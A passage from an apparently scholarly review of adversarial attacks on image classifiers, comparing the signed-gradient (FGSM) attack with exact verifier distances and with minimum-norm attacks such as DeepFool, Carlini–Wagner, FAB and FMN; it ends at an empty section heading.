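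Carlini and colleagues attribute the errors to gradient descent settling in a local minimum. When they took a small step from the original image towards the nearest adversarial example and ran gradient descent from there, it converged to that example. Taking a random step first did not help much. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example for most of the targets.

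Every search had a fixed target, so the choice of rival is unlikely to explain the bad start. More likely, some slopes changed sign between the image and the boundary, as in the example with the kink. The failure of random steps fits this explanation, because a random start is unlikely to get past many kinks at once.

The paper tabulates distances but gives no angles between the nearest adversarial examples and the signed gradient. It also gives no distances for FGSM, although it reports that iterative attacks do much better than single-step ones. Its evidence about FGSM is therefore indirect. If gradient descent starts by moving away from the nearest adversarial example, a single step along the signed gradient is unlikely to move towards it, but the paper does not report how many of the 90 searches started that way.

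Carlini and colleagues also counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But the adversarial examples were about four times as far away on the adversarially trained network. In the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average minimum distance was 0.165 on that network and 0.039 on the ordinary one. If the counts really were similar, adversarial training had spread out the points where ReLUs switch without reducing the number an attack had to cross. That might be why the attack overshot by about the same percentage on both networks.

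### How many adversarial examples PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, fast enough to check all 10,000 MNIST test images. They trained a separate copy of a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs for each perturbation budget, using a method that lowers a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. For every image, the verifier either found an adversarial example within the budget or proved that none existed.

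| L-infinity budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images on which PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

The error rates include images that the network misclassifies without any attack, which makes PGD look better than it was. The last column excludes them. At a budget of 0.2, for example, 6.45 per cent of all images were correctly classified but had an adversarial example within that budget, and PGD found one for 5.31 per cent of all images. At 0.4, PGD missed 976 of the 2,285 vulnerable images.

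Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion to see which ones PGD missed. PGD was very successful when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached the budget. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is barely within the budget, there are few others, and these regions are probably small. They ran PGD from one random start per image for this comparison, so more starts would probably have found some of the examples it missed.

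For images with the same minimum distortion, PGD also generally succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit PGD's weakness by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget. The network would then look robust when tested with PGD, even though it isn't.

These misses are compatible with the small average errors that Carlini and colleagues found, which they took as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient attacks are about as strong as attacks get. An attack that overshoots the minimum distortion by 10 per cent gives a good estimate of its average, but can give a poor estimate of robust accuracy. It will miss most images whose nearest adversarial example lies in the last tenth of the budget, and there may be many of those. Neither result offers much reassurance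 about a single image, because the attack can overshoot by 40 per cent and its output does not show when this happens.

### FGSM measured against exact distances

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made the comparison most relevant to the signed gradient. They took about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine networks per dataset, using three architectures and three training methods. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 weights. They computed the exact L-infinity distances with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, and the experiment took about 45,000 core-hours.

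For each image, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest FGSM step that changed the network's classification. The ratio of that step to the minimum distortion shows how much farther away the boundary is along the signed gradient than in the best direction. They also tuned the other attacks to find close adversarial examples. The table shows how much each attack's distance exceeded the exact minimum on average.

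| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Closest result from seven attacks | 4% | 2% |

FGSM's average error is much smaller than in the examples worked by hand, where it overestimated the minimum distortion by a factor of two or more. If the boundary were flat, an overestimate of 44 per cent would mean that the signed gradient had the wrong sign on pixels that account for about 15 per cent of the total slope, and an overestimate of 32 per cent would put that share at 12 per cent. The signed gradient therefore seems to have the right sign for most of the slope on these networks, although it could be wrong on a much larger share of the pixels if their slopes are small.

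FGSM's error varied a lot from image to image. Its distance was within 1/255 (one brightness level in an ordinary image file) of the exact distance on 28 per cent of the MNIST images and 69 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Marro and Lombardi also used a straight-line formula to predict the exact distance from each attack's distance. On MNIST, FGSM's distance accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the exact distance, and the closest result from all seven attacks accounted for 99 per cent. FGSM does not overshoot by a constant percentage, which would be easy to correct.

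On CIFAR-10, PGD overshot by 19 per cent even with up to 5,000 steps, while DeepFool overshot by only 6 per cent. DeepFool may do better there because it compares the rival classes, which mattered more than extra steps in the linear classifier with three classes. On MNIST, PGD did better than DeepFool. The MNIST networks may be less linear around their inputs, as Gowal and colleagues thought their own network was. If so, following the gradient as it changes would matter more than picking the right rival class. Marro and Lombardi did not test either explanation.

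The results may not carry over to larger networks. Five of the six architectures have a single hidden layer, and the CIFAR-10 networks classify only 32 to 56 per cent of images correctly. The averages also exclude cases where the verifier could not prove it had found the nearest adversarial example, about 12 per cent on MNIST and 16 per cent on CIFAR-10. If those cases involve more unstable ReLUs, as seems likely, the signed gradient is most likely to be wrong in them.

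### How large a network a verifier can handle

Because the problem is NP-hard, a complete verifier can take exponentially long in the worst case. In practice, the time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. In Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST network for a budget of 0.1, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were possibly unstable, and verifying each image took 3.5 seconds. When they trained the same architecture on PGD examples instead, 546 were possibly unstable and each image took 136 seconds.

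A much larger network can be easier to verify than a small one. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 per cent of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, but on 16 per cent for an MNIST network with 500. Training had made most of the larger network's ReLUs stable. It also misclassified 73 per cent of the test images without any attack.

Incomplete verifiers are faster because they solve only a relaxed version of the problem. They give a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but this can be far below the true minimum. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best such guarantee under L-infinity was less than half the minimum distortion. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared these guarantees with PGD's distances on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10,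 and found that PGD's were typically 1.5 to 5 times as large. Such guarantees are too loose to show whether an attack's distance is 10 per cent or 40 per cent above the minimum.

Complete verifiers have improved since then, and an annual competition tracks their progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The 2026 problems included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, at about 100 seconds per question, and 18 questions about VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast relaxations on graphics processors with the same kind of splitting that Tjeng and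 colleagues' solver uses.

Those sizes overstate how large a network can be for verifiers to find its nearest adversarial examples. A network can be included in the competition even if no verifier answered every question about it. Each robustness question also fixes the perturbation budget in advance, so finding the minimum distortion for one image takes answers at several budgets, and the questions are hardest when the budget is close to the minimum.

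Rounding also causes problems at a nearest adversarial example, because two scores tie there and a tiny numerical difference between two programs can determine whether the answer has changed. Ladner and colleagues now require a counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

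Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran the full binary search with recent verifiers, testing several radii in parallel and stopping any query that another answer had made unnecessary. This worked for 12 fully connected MNIST networks. On 11 of them, the minimum distortions were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so a few very robust images can raise the average. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distances for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of German traffic signs.

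## Large image classifiers, where the nearest adversarial example is approximated

No complete verifier can find the nearest adversarial example for an ordinary ImageNet network in a reasonable time, so researchers compare FGSM with minimum-norm attacks. The distance these attacks find is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, which may well be smaller. Carlini and Wagner warn that the bound may be useless if the attack is weak and often fails.

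An upper bound can still prove that the signed gradient misses the nearest adversarial example. Suppose FGSM first changes the classifier's answer at a step of 4/255, and a minimum-norm attack finds an adversarial example at 2/255. FGSM has then overestimated the minimum distortion at least twofold, and fourfold if the true minimum is 1/255. The measured gap is therefore a lower bound on the true gap. Agreement between the two attacks proves much less, because if both stop at 4/255, they may both have missed something closer, as FGSM and PGD did in the example with the kink.

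The direction of the nearest adversarial example is less certain than its distance, as with a verifier's answer, so the angle between the attack's result and the signed gradient is only weak evidence of that direction.

### DeepFool

DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats from there until the predicted class changes. At each point it computes the margin m_k over every rival class k and the gradient of that margin. Dividing each margin by the dual norm of its gradient gives the distance to that rival's boundary if the scores were linear, and DeepFool picks the rival j with the smallest distance. It then steps to the estimated boundary using the closed-form solution for a linear classifier, which is proportional to the gradient of m_j under L2 and to the signs of that gradient under L-infinity.

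Once DeepFool reaches the decision boundary, it lengthens the total change to the image by 2 per cent so that the image crosses to the other side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the method usually needed fewer than three steps.

The L-infinity version is itself a signed-gradient attack. Its first step has the same direction as FGSM's when there are two classes, but can differ when there are more, because it uses the margin over one chosen rival class, while FGSM uses the cross-entropy loss. Later steps can also reverse some of the signs.

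DeepFool is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it may not find the smallest change. It overshoots, for example, on the smooth two-class classifier from the hand-worked examples, which has margin 1 − 0.5u₁ − 0.1u₂ + u₁u₂. The nearest adversarial example there is 0.82 away along (+, −). DeepFool's first step goes to (1.67, 1.67), where its linear approximation gives a margin of zero but the real margin is 2.78. Three more steps bring it back to (0.14, 0.14), where the slope in u₂ has changed sign. The fifth step lands on (2.48, −2.19), which is adversarial, so DeepFool stops. This example has the right signs but is three times as far away as the nearest one.

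Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM on six networks. The table divides FGSM's average distance by DeepFool's.

| Network | Dataset | L-infinity ratio | L2 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | not reported | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | not reported | 25 |

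The L-infinity column exaggerates the gap even though FGSM was designed for that norm, because FGSM used one budget for all images, set to fool the network on 90 per cent of them. If the steps FGSM needs on different images followed an exponential distribution, that budget would be 2.3 times the average step, a factor that is by itself about as large as the L-infinity gaps. When Marro and Lombardi set FGSM's budget separately for each image on their small networks, its distances were only about a fifth to a quarter longer than DeepFool's.

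The ImageNet ratios are harder to explain. If the gradient's entries are roughly Gaussian, taking signs makes the change about 1.25 times as long under L2. Together with the factor of 2.3 from the shared budget, this gives about 2.9, far below 25. The rest could come from curvature, unevenly spread gradients, the choice among 1,000 classes, or a few images on which FGSM needs a very large change to fool the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large budget. Their comparison cannot separate these causes.

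The extra distance also affected training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples for five more passes through the data. DeepFool's examples made the MNIST networks about 50 per cent more robust, whereas FGSM's examples sometimes made networks less robust. This seems to be at least partly because FGSM's changes were longer, since doubling or tripling the length of DeepFool's changes also reduced the resulting network's robustness. In another test, they trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both attacks. The FGSM measurements overstated the benefit and did not show that robustness fell after the first pass.

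### The Carlini–Wagner attack

DeepFool has nothing to pull it back towards the original image. The Carlini–Wagner attack includes the distance in the quantity it minimises. For a target class t, it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · h(x + δ), where h = max(best other score − score of t, 0)

The second term is zero once the classifier outputs t, so from then on only the distance matters. The L2 version uses the squared length. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh w + 1)/2 and adjusts w, which can take any value.

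The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the attack stays near the original image and never reaches the target class. If it is too large, the attack lowers h as quickly as possible, regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their tests, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. FGSM, which was built for speed, needs one gradient.

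The attack can still get stuck in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting it from random points no farther from the image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The choice of h also affects the distance found. On MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes, the score difference gave an average L2 distance of 3.47, while an objective using cross-entropy gave 4.35, about 25 per cent more. Carlini and Wagner also tried an objective that uses the target's probability. That objective is almost flat at a confidently classified image, so c had to be about a million on average for the search to start moving. The objective becomes steep nearer the boundary, where such a large c makes the attack cross it too quickly.

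In one extreme case on ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner fooled the Inception v3 network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which shifts its brightness by one level out of 255. When changes are this small, rounding to whole brightness levels can undo an attack, so they repaired such cases by adjusting one pixel at a time. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM with a step of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels.

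### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, starts from the same linear estimate as DeepFool but also uses the original image at each step. It picks the rival class whose estimated boundary is closest. On that boundary, it finds the valid point nearest to the current position, which is roughly where DeepFool would go, and the valid point nearest to the original image. FAB then moves to a weighted average of the two, usually going slightly past it.

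Under L-infinity, and ignoring pixel limits, the second point is the one FGSM would reach from the original image if it used the margin's gradient at the current position. As FAB approaches the boundary, it therefore uses gradient signs computed near the adversarial example, as the rule for nearest adversarial examples requires.

On the smooth two-class classifier, DeepFool stopped at a distance of 2.48. If we take the linear estimate at that point and find the point on the estimated boundary nearest to the original input, the distance drops to 1.27. Repeating this twice reduces it to 0.89 and then to 0.82, the minimum distortion.

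FAB moves more cautiously than this. Croce and Hein limit the weight on the second point to 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 0.05 for larger images, because an estimate made at the current position is less reliable near the original image. Each time FAB finds an adversarial example, it shrinks the change to the image by 10 per cent and continues from there, whereas DeepFool would stop.

Croce and Hein tested the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five L-infinity budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 58.8 per cent under DeepFool, 46.1 per cent under PGD with 100 restarts and 45.5 per cent under FAB with 100 restarts. In the worst case, DeepFool's estimate was 78 percentage points above the best attack's. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the averages were 35.6 per cent for DeepFool, 26.9 for PGD and 27.8 for FAB, with ten restarts for the last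 two. PGD, which takes many signed steps within a known budget, gave the lowest robust accuracy in 13 of the 15 comparisons and worked slightly better on these larger images than FAB, which follows the decision boundary.

Calculating a gradient for every rival class takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes, so for these datasets Croce and Hein consider only one likely rival class in each run, starting with the second most likely class. This version almost always found more adversarial examples than the original on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and almost always fewer on MNIST. It is part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences.

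### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, or FMN, moves much as PGD does but changes the budget as it goes. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the budget to the current distance plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, it slightly lowers the budget when the current point is adversarial and slightly raises it when it is not. These adjustments shrink over time, so the attack crosses back and forth over the boundary and settles near it. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up that tunes the attack's settings, starts with no budget limit so that the attack can explore freely in its first steps.

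FMN also changes the direction of each step. With m for the margin over the best rival and α for the step size, the update is

δ ← δ − α · ∇m / ‖∇m‖₂

followed by clipping to the budget and the valid pixel range. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* points out that this rescales the gradient but keeps its direction. Take the earlier gradient with one entry of 10 and 99 entries of 0.1. A signed step moves all 100 coordinates equally, whereas FMN's first step moves the steep coordinate 100 times as far as each of the others. Once the steep coordinate reaches the budget, it stops there and the rest slowly catch up. Under L-infinity, an FMN change thus starts out resembling the gradient and comes to resemble a vector of signs. If the attack stops early, many of the shallow coordinates will not have moved far enough.

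FMN moves toward whichever rival class has the highest score, so on the linear classifier with three classes it moves toward B and does no better than FGSM.

### How close each attack gets

Cinà and colleagues compared these attacks in AttackBench under a common limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as FGSM, they doubled or halved the budget until they had one that succeeded and one that failed, then narrowed the range with a binary search. This gives FGSM a separate distance for each image and avoids the main problem with the DeepFool comparison.

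For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any attack found as the best known distance. The largest of these for a given classifier is ε₀. To score an attack, the benchmark subtracts the attack's distance from ε₀ for each correctly classified image, counting zero if the attack failed or its distance exceeded ε₀. The score is the sum of these differences as a percentage of the sum that the best known distances would give.

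An attack's score depends on ε₀ as well as on its distances, so a score of 67 does not mean that the distances were a third too long. Suppose the best known distances average 2/255, an attack's distances average 4/255 after the cap, and ε₀ is 8/255. The attack's distances are twice the best known on average, and its score is (8 − 4)/(8 − 2), or 67 per cent. If one very robust image raised ε₀ to 20/255 without noticeably changing the averages, the same attack would score 89 per cent. Scores are therefore much better for comparing attacks on one classifier than for comparing classifiers.

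The table gives L-infinity scores on the five CIFAR-10 classifiers for one of the better implementations of each attack. BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats FGSM in small steps within the budget. APGD is the refined version of PGD that scored highest overall, run here against several target classes.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
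|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 |
| BIM | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 |
| APGD | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 |

The most informative comparison is between FGSM and BIM. Both take the signs of the loss gradient, but BIM recomputes the gradient as it moves, which raised the score on the undefended network from 56.2 to 98.4. FGSM therefore does worse under L-infinity because the signs at the original image are wrong for some pixels, not because it takes signs. Most of these errors disappear when the attack recomputes the gradient along the way. A single step along the unsigned gradient, which keeps the gradient's proportions, also did poorly under L2. It scored about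 38, among the lowest of the L2 attacks.

On ImageNet, Ozbulak and colleagues found that iterated FGSM needed more iterations than the other attacks they compared when they held the total perturbation equal. They attribute this to the sign operation, which discards the size of the gradient at each pixel. Losing that information is a disadvantage when the total perturbation is limited, but not under L-infinity, which limits only the largest change to any pixel.

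The gap between FGSM and the other attacks was smallest on the network with a certified defence, where FGSM beat FMN and DeepFool. Training for provable robustness tends to keep ReLUs from switching within the budget, as in Tjeng and colleagues' networks. The gradient signs at the original image would then stay correct over a larger distance, which could explain the result, but Cinà and colleagues did not test this.

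FAB and DeepFool almost completely failed on the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's scores jump when the set of kept activations changes, so these attacks probably estimate the distance to the boundary very poorly when they divide a margin by the size of its gradient. FGSM and BIM don't use the gradient's size. Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the top-ranked attacks also set their step size independently of the gradient's length. A minimum-norm attack can therefore estimate the minimum distortion less accurately than a single signed step, even though it is designed to find that minimum.

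No attack scored 100 on average, so the best known distances come from a mixture of attacks. These distances are only upper bounds on the true minimum. Combining attacks came close to the exact minimum on Marro and Lombardi's small networks, but attacks that work in similar ways can all miss the same adversarial example, and an attack could still score high when this happens.

For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues dropped some of the attacks that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, and they give no score for FGSM. BIM again did well, scoring 98.0, while the best attack scored 99.2. One implementation of APGD scored 97.0 using a loss that compares the correct class's score with the other classes' scores, and another scored 39.1 using cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole difference, since BIM normally uses cross-entropy too.

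### From distances to angles

These comparisons measure distances and success rates, which do not determine the angle between two changes to an image. The same excess distance can come from wrong signs on a few pixels with large gradients or on many pixels with small gradients.

Tariolle and Yger measured angles on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, but for attacks that try random changes and do not minimise distance. They first ran an attack that only lowered the correct class's probability, and noted which class the image ended up in. They then ran a second attack that targeted that class from the start. After 500 iterations, the average cosine between the two attacks' changes to the image was 0.17, an angle of about 80 degrees. When the first attack switched to targeting the most probable incorrect class after about seven iterations, the cosine rose to 0.87, or about 30 degrees.

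On a network with 1,000 classes, changing the objective can therefore rotate the perturbation by almost 90 degrees. The angle between FGSM and a minimum-norm attack would reflect both this effect and curvature, unless both attacks used the margin over the same rival class.

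## Why the signed gradient often succeeds without being the nearest direction

On most of the networks described so far, FGSM needs larger changes than the best attacks do, yet with an ordinary budget it fools undefended classifiers on most images. Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly around their inputs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a step can have the wrong sign on a large share of the pixels and still cross the boundary.

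### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They argued that, as in their linear digit classifier, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on the output. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should ignore smaller differences. But a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 coordinates, and moving each of them by 1/255 in the right direction changes a weighted sum of them by about 1,050 times the average size of a weight.

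Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make deep networks behave linearly to make them easier to train. ReLUs are linear on each side of zero, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly on the nearly straight part of the curve. An attack that is optimal for a linear model should therefore also work against a deep network, even though the network is not a weighted sum.

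On MNIST, FGSM with a step of 0.25 raised the error rate of a ten-class classifier with linear scores to 99.9 per cent. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, had an error rate of 89.4 per cent and an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 raised the error rate of a convolutional maxout network to 87.15 per cent. The preprocessed CIFAR-10 pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this step was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

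They also produced adversarial examples reliably by rotating the image slightly towards the gradient, so taking signs was not essential. But random directions seem to come near an adversarial example only rarely, since a maxout network trained on images with random noise of ±ε at each pixel still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM examples.

### The line from an image to its FGSM version

If a ReLU network were exactly linear between an image and its FGSM version, its output would have no kinks on the line between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this without sampling. The input to each first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate along the line, so it crosses zero at most once, at a point they can calculate. These points divide the line into segments, and the same calculation works within each segment for the next layer. After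 the last layer, the network is exactly linear on each segment.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to FGSM examples that had changed the network's answer, and found that the lines crossed many linear pieces. On one normally trained network, the FGSM line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. This may be a side effect of the attack working as Goodfellow and colleagues described. A direction that changes the output a lot probably also changes the inputs to many hidden units a lot, so more ReLUs reach their switching points.

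Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that crossing many pieces would not matter if the gradient stayed roughly constant, so they compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The mean error was above 250 per cent, and they concluded that their results falsify the fundamental assumption behind the linear explanation.

The result rules out a constant gradient on these lines, but FGSM only requires the signs to stay the same. An error of 250 per cent could mean that every slope became 3.5 times as steep, which would leave every sign right, or that every slope reversed and became 1.5 times as steep, which would make every sign wrong. Even in logistic regression, where the signs never change, the error can be large if one measures the gradient of the loss, which is about 75 times as long at the boundary as at a margin of 5.

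A short formula gives the exact condition for FGSM to succeed. Take the margin over the class that the attack reaches, and let aᵢ be the average rate, along the line, at which this margin falls as coordinate i increases. Let q be the share of the total slope Σ|aᵢ| that lies on coordinates where FGSM's sign matches the sign of aᵢ. Over a step of size ε, the margin falls by

ε · (2q − 1) · Σ|aᵢ|

This does not assume linearity, because the change along any line is the average slope times the distance. The margin falls only if q is more than half. Every FGSM example in Sotoudeh and Thakur's test had changed the network's answer, so the signs at the original image must have been right for more than half of the average slope on every line. Their test therefore could not have refuted this weaker version of the linear explanation.

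For the same reason, FGSM's success is not strong evidence of linearity. Any signed step that works must have q above half, however curved the network is. How far q is above half is more informative. Marro and Lombardi's exact distances suggest that q is about 85 to 88 per cent on small networks, if the boundary is flat.

### Many kinks and a steady gradient

A network can have hundreds of kinks along a line while its gradient hardly changes. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and random weights, which classify an input by the sign of the output. They scaled each input of d numbers to a Euclidean length of √d. With high probability, the output is then at most a constant, the gradient's length is at least a constant, and the gradient barely changes within any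 distance much smaller than √d. One gradient step of constant length therefore changes the output's sign. The proof covers smooth activation functions and ReLUs, if the hidden layer is neither very narrow nor exponentially wide.

Suppose such a ReLU network has 10,000 inputs and 100,000 hidden units. A typical step of length 2, which is 2 per cent of the input's length, switches about 640 ReLUs but changes the gradient by only about 11 per cent of its length. Each ReLU contributes so little to the gradient that switching several hundred of them has little effect. The number of linear pieces the network has along a line is therefore a poor measure of how nonlinear it is.

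Bubeck and colleagues also tried 100 inputs on each of 100 random networks for every architecture. With one hidden layer and more than 50 input and 50 hidden units, a gradient step changed the sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but only at larger sizes.

They describe the theorem as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. But it applies to untrained networks, and training could make the gradient much less steady. It also concerns the plain gradient under L2, but a signed step should work on untrained networks too, because the gradient's entries are close to Gaussian. The signed step has to be only about 1.25 times as long as the plain gradient step, which is well within the region where the gradient is steady.

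Bubeck and colleagues note that for ReLU networks, a fixed direction also works reliably across inputs. It is the sum of the weight vectors of all the hidden units, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the unit's effect on the output. The gradient at a particular input is the same sum over only the active units, which are about half of them. The fixed direction is therefore about 45 degrees from the gradient, and a step along it has to be about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient to have the same effect. Because the gradient changes little near the input, the smallest L2 change that succeeds is almost parallel to the gradient, not to the fixed direction.

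### How many signs have to be right

FGSM can succeed with more wrong signs when the budget is larger. Suppose the budget is c times the step that would be enough if every sign matched the average slope. By the formula, the attack succeeds when q is at least (1 + 1/c)/2. The signs therefore have to be right for all of the slope if c is 1, for 75 per cent of it if c is 2, and for 55 per cent if c is 10.

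Published perturbation budgets are often several times the minimum distortion. On Carlini and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, the nearest adversarial examples that the verifier found were 0.038 away on average. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25, which is more than six times as large. If their network had similar distances and a flat boundary, that step would have crossed the boundary with the right signs on pixels that made up only about 58 per cent of the gradient's total absolute value.

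To test this, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, took one FGSM step of 0.05 on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with the correct sign on a random 20 per cent of the coordinates and a random sign on the rest. About 60 per cent of the signs were then correct, which gives a cosine of 0.2 with the signed gradient, or an angle of about 78 degrees. The classifier misclassified more than 60 per cent of the images. This figure seems to include images that it would have misclassified anyway. If those were about a fifth of the total, the step caused errors on about half of the others.

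To first order, a step with 60 per cent of its signs chosen correctly in this way has a fifth of the full effect. Where the attack succeeded, a step of about 0.01 (between two and three brightness levels) would probably have been enough if all the signs were right. The attack could succeed with so many wrong signs because its budget was about five times that size.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, repeated the experiment on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, leaving out images that the classifier got wrong without an attack. They also tested a step that kept the correct signs on the 30 per cent of coordinates with the steepest slopes and randomised the rest. Its cosine with the signed gradient was about 0.3, and it gave a misclassification rate of about 70 per cent on all three datasets. If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, those coordinates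 account for 58 per cent of the total slope, so the step keeps 58 per cent of its first-order effect. The attack should therefore work better than one would expect from the cosine alone.

The success rates fell sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used their L2 budgets, which allowed smaller signed steps. The step per pixel was 0.11 on MNIST, down from 0.3 under L-infinity, and 2.3 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, down from 12. Even with every sign right, FGSM failed on 32 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images at this smaller step. Much of the tolerance for wrong signs in the first experiment therefore came from its larger budget.

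Their own attack, SignHunter, did better than FGSM under the same L2 budget on CIFAR-10, failing on 21 per cent of images. It uses the classifier's loss but has no access to its gradient. It starts with an arbitrary pattern of signs and flips the whole pattern, then each half, each quarter and so on, keeping each flip that raises the loss. SignHunter needs up to 6,144 queries to be sure of recovering every sign of the gradient, but successful attacks took 692 on average, so it usually succeeded before it could have recovered them all.

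SignHunter may do better than FGSM because it measures the loss after a full-size step, which accounts for slopes that change sign on the way to the boundary. It can also start again from the point it has reached if it has queries left, which makes it more like an iterative attack on the hardest images.

On an undefended MNIST network with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, SignHunter fooled the classifier on all 1,000 images with an average of 12 queries. Twelve decisions to keep or reject a sign flip can lead to at most 4,096 of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sign patterns. This is too little information to determine the sign of the gradient at every pixel, but the budget was large enough for the attack to succeed without it.

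In a hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that starts from a sign pattern, built without queries from the image's mixture of coarse and fine detail. On ResNet-50, the boundary was 0.078 away on average along this pattern, compared with 0.363 along Gaussian noise. The attack then flips groups of signs and keeps the changes that bring the boundary closer. With perturbations limited to 0.05, one version succeeded on 37 per cent of images within ten queries and 95.5 per cent within 1,000.

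Liu and colleagues tracked the cosine between the attack's current pattern and the signed gradient, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, and found that it rose during the search. This is good evidence that the signed gradient is a useful direction, but they treat it as the ideal direction, which the experiment does not establish. A pattern can become more like the signed gradient on average and still end up closer to a different, better pattern. They also plotted fitted straight lines instead of the raw averages, so readers cannot tell from the plot whether the cosine levels off.

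### Many directions at once

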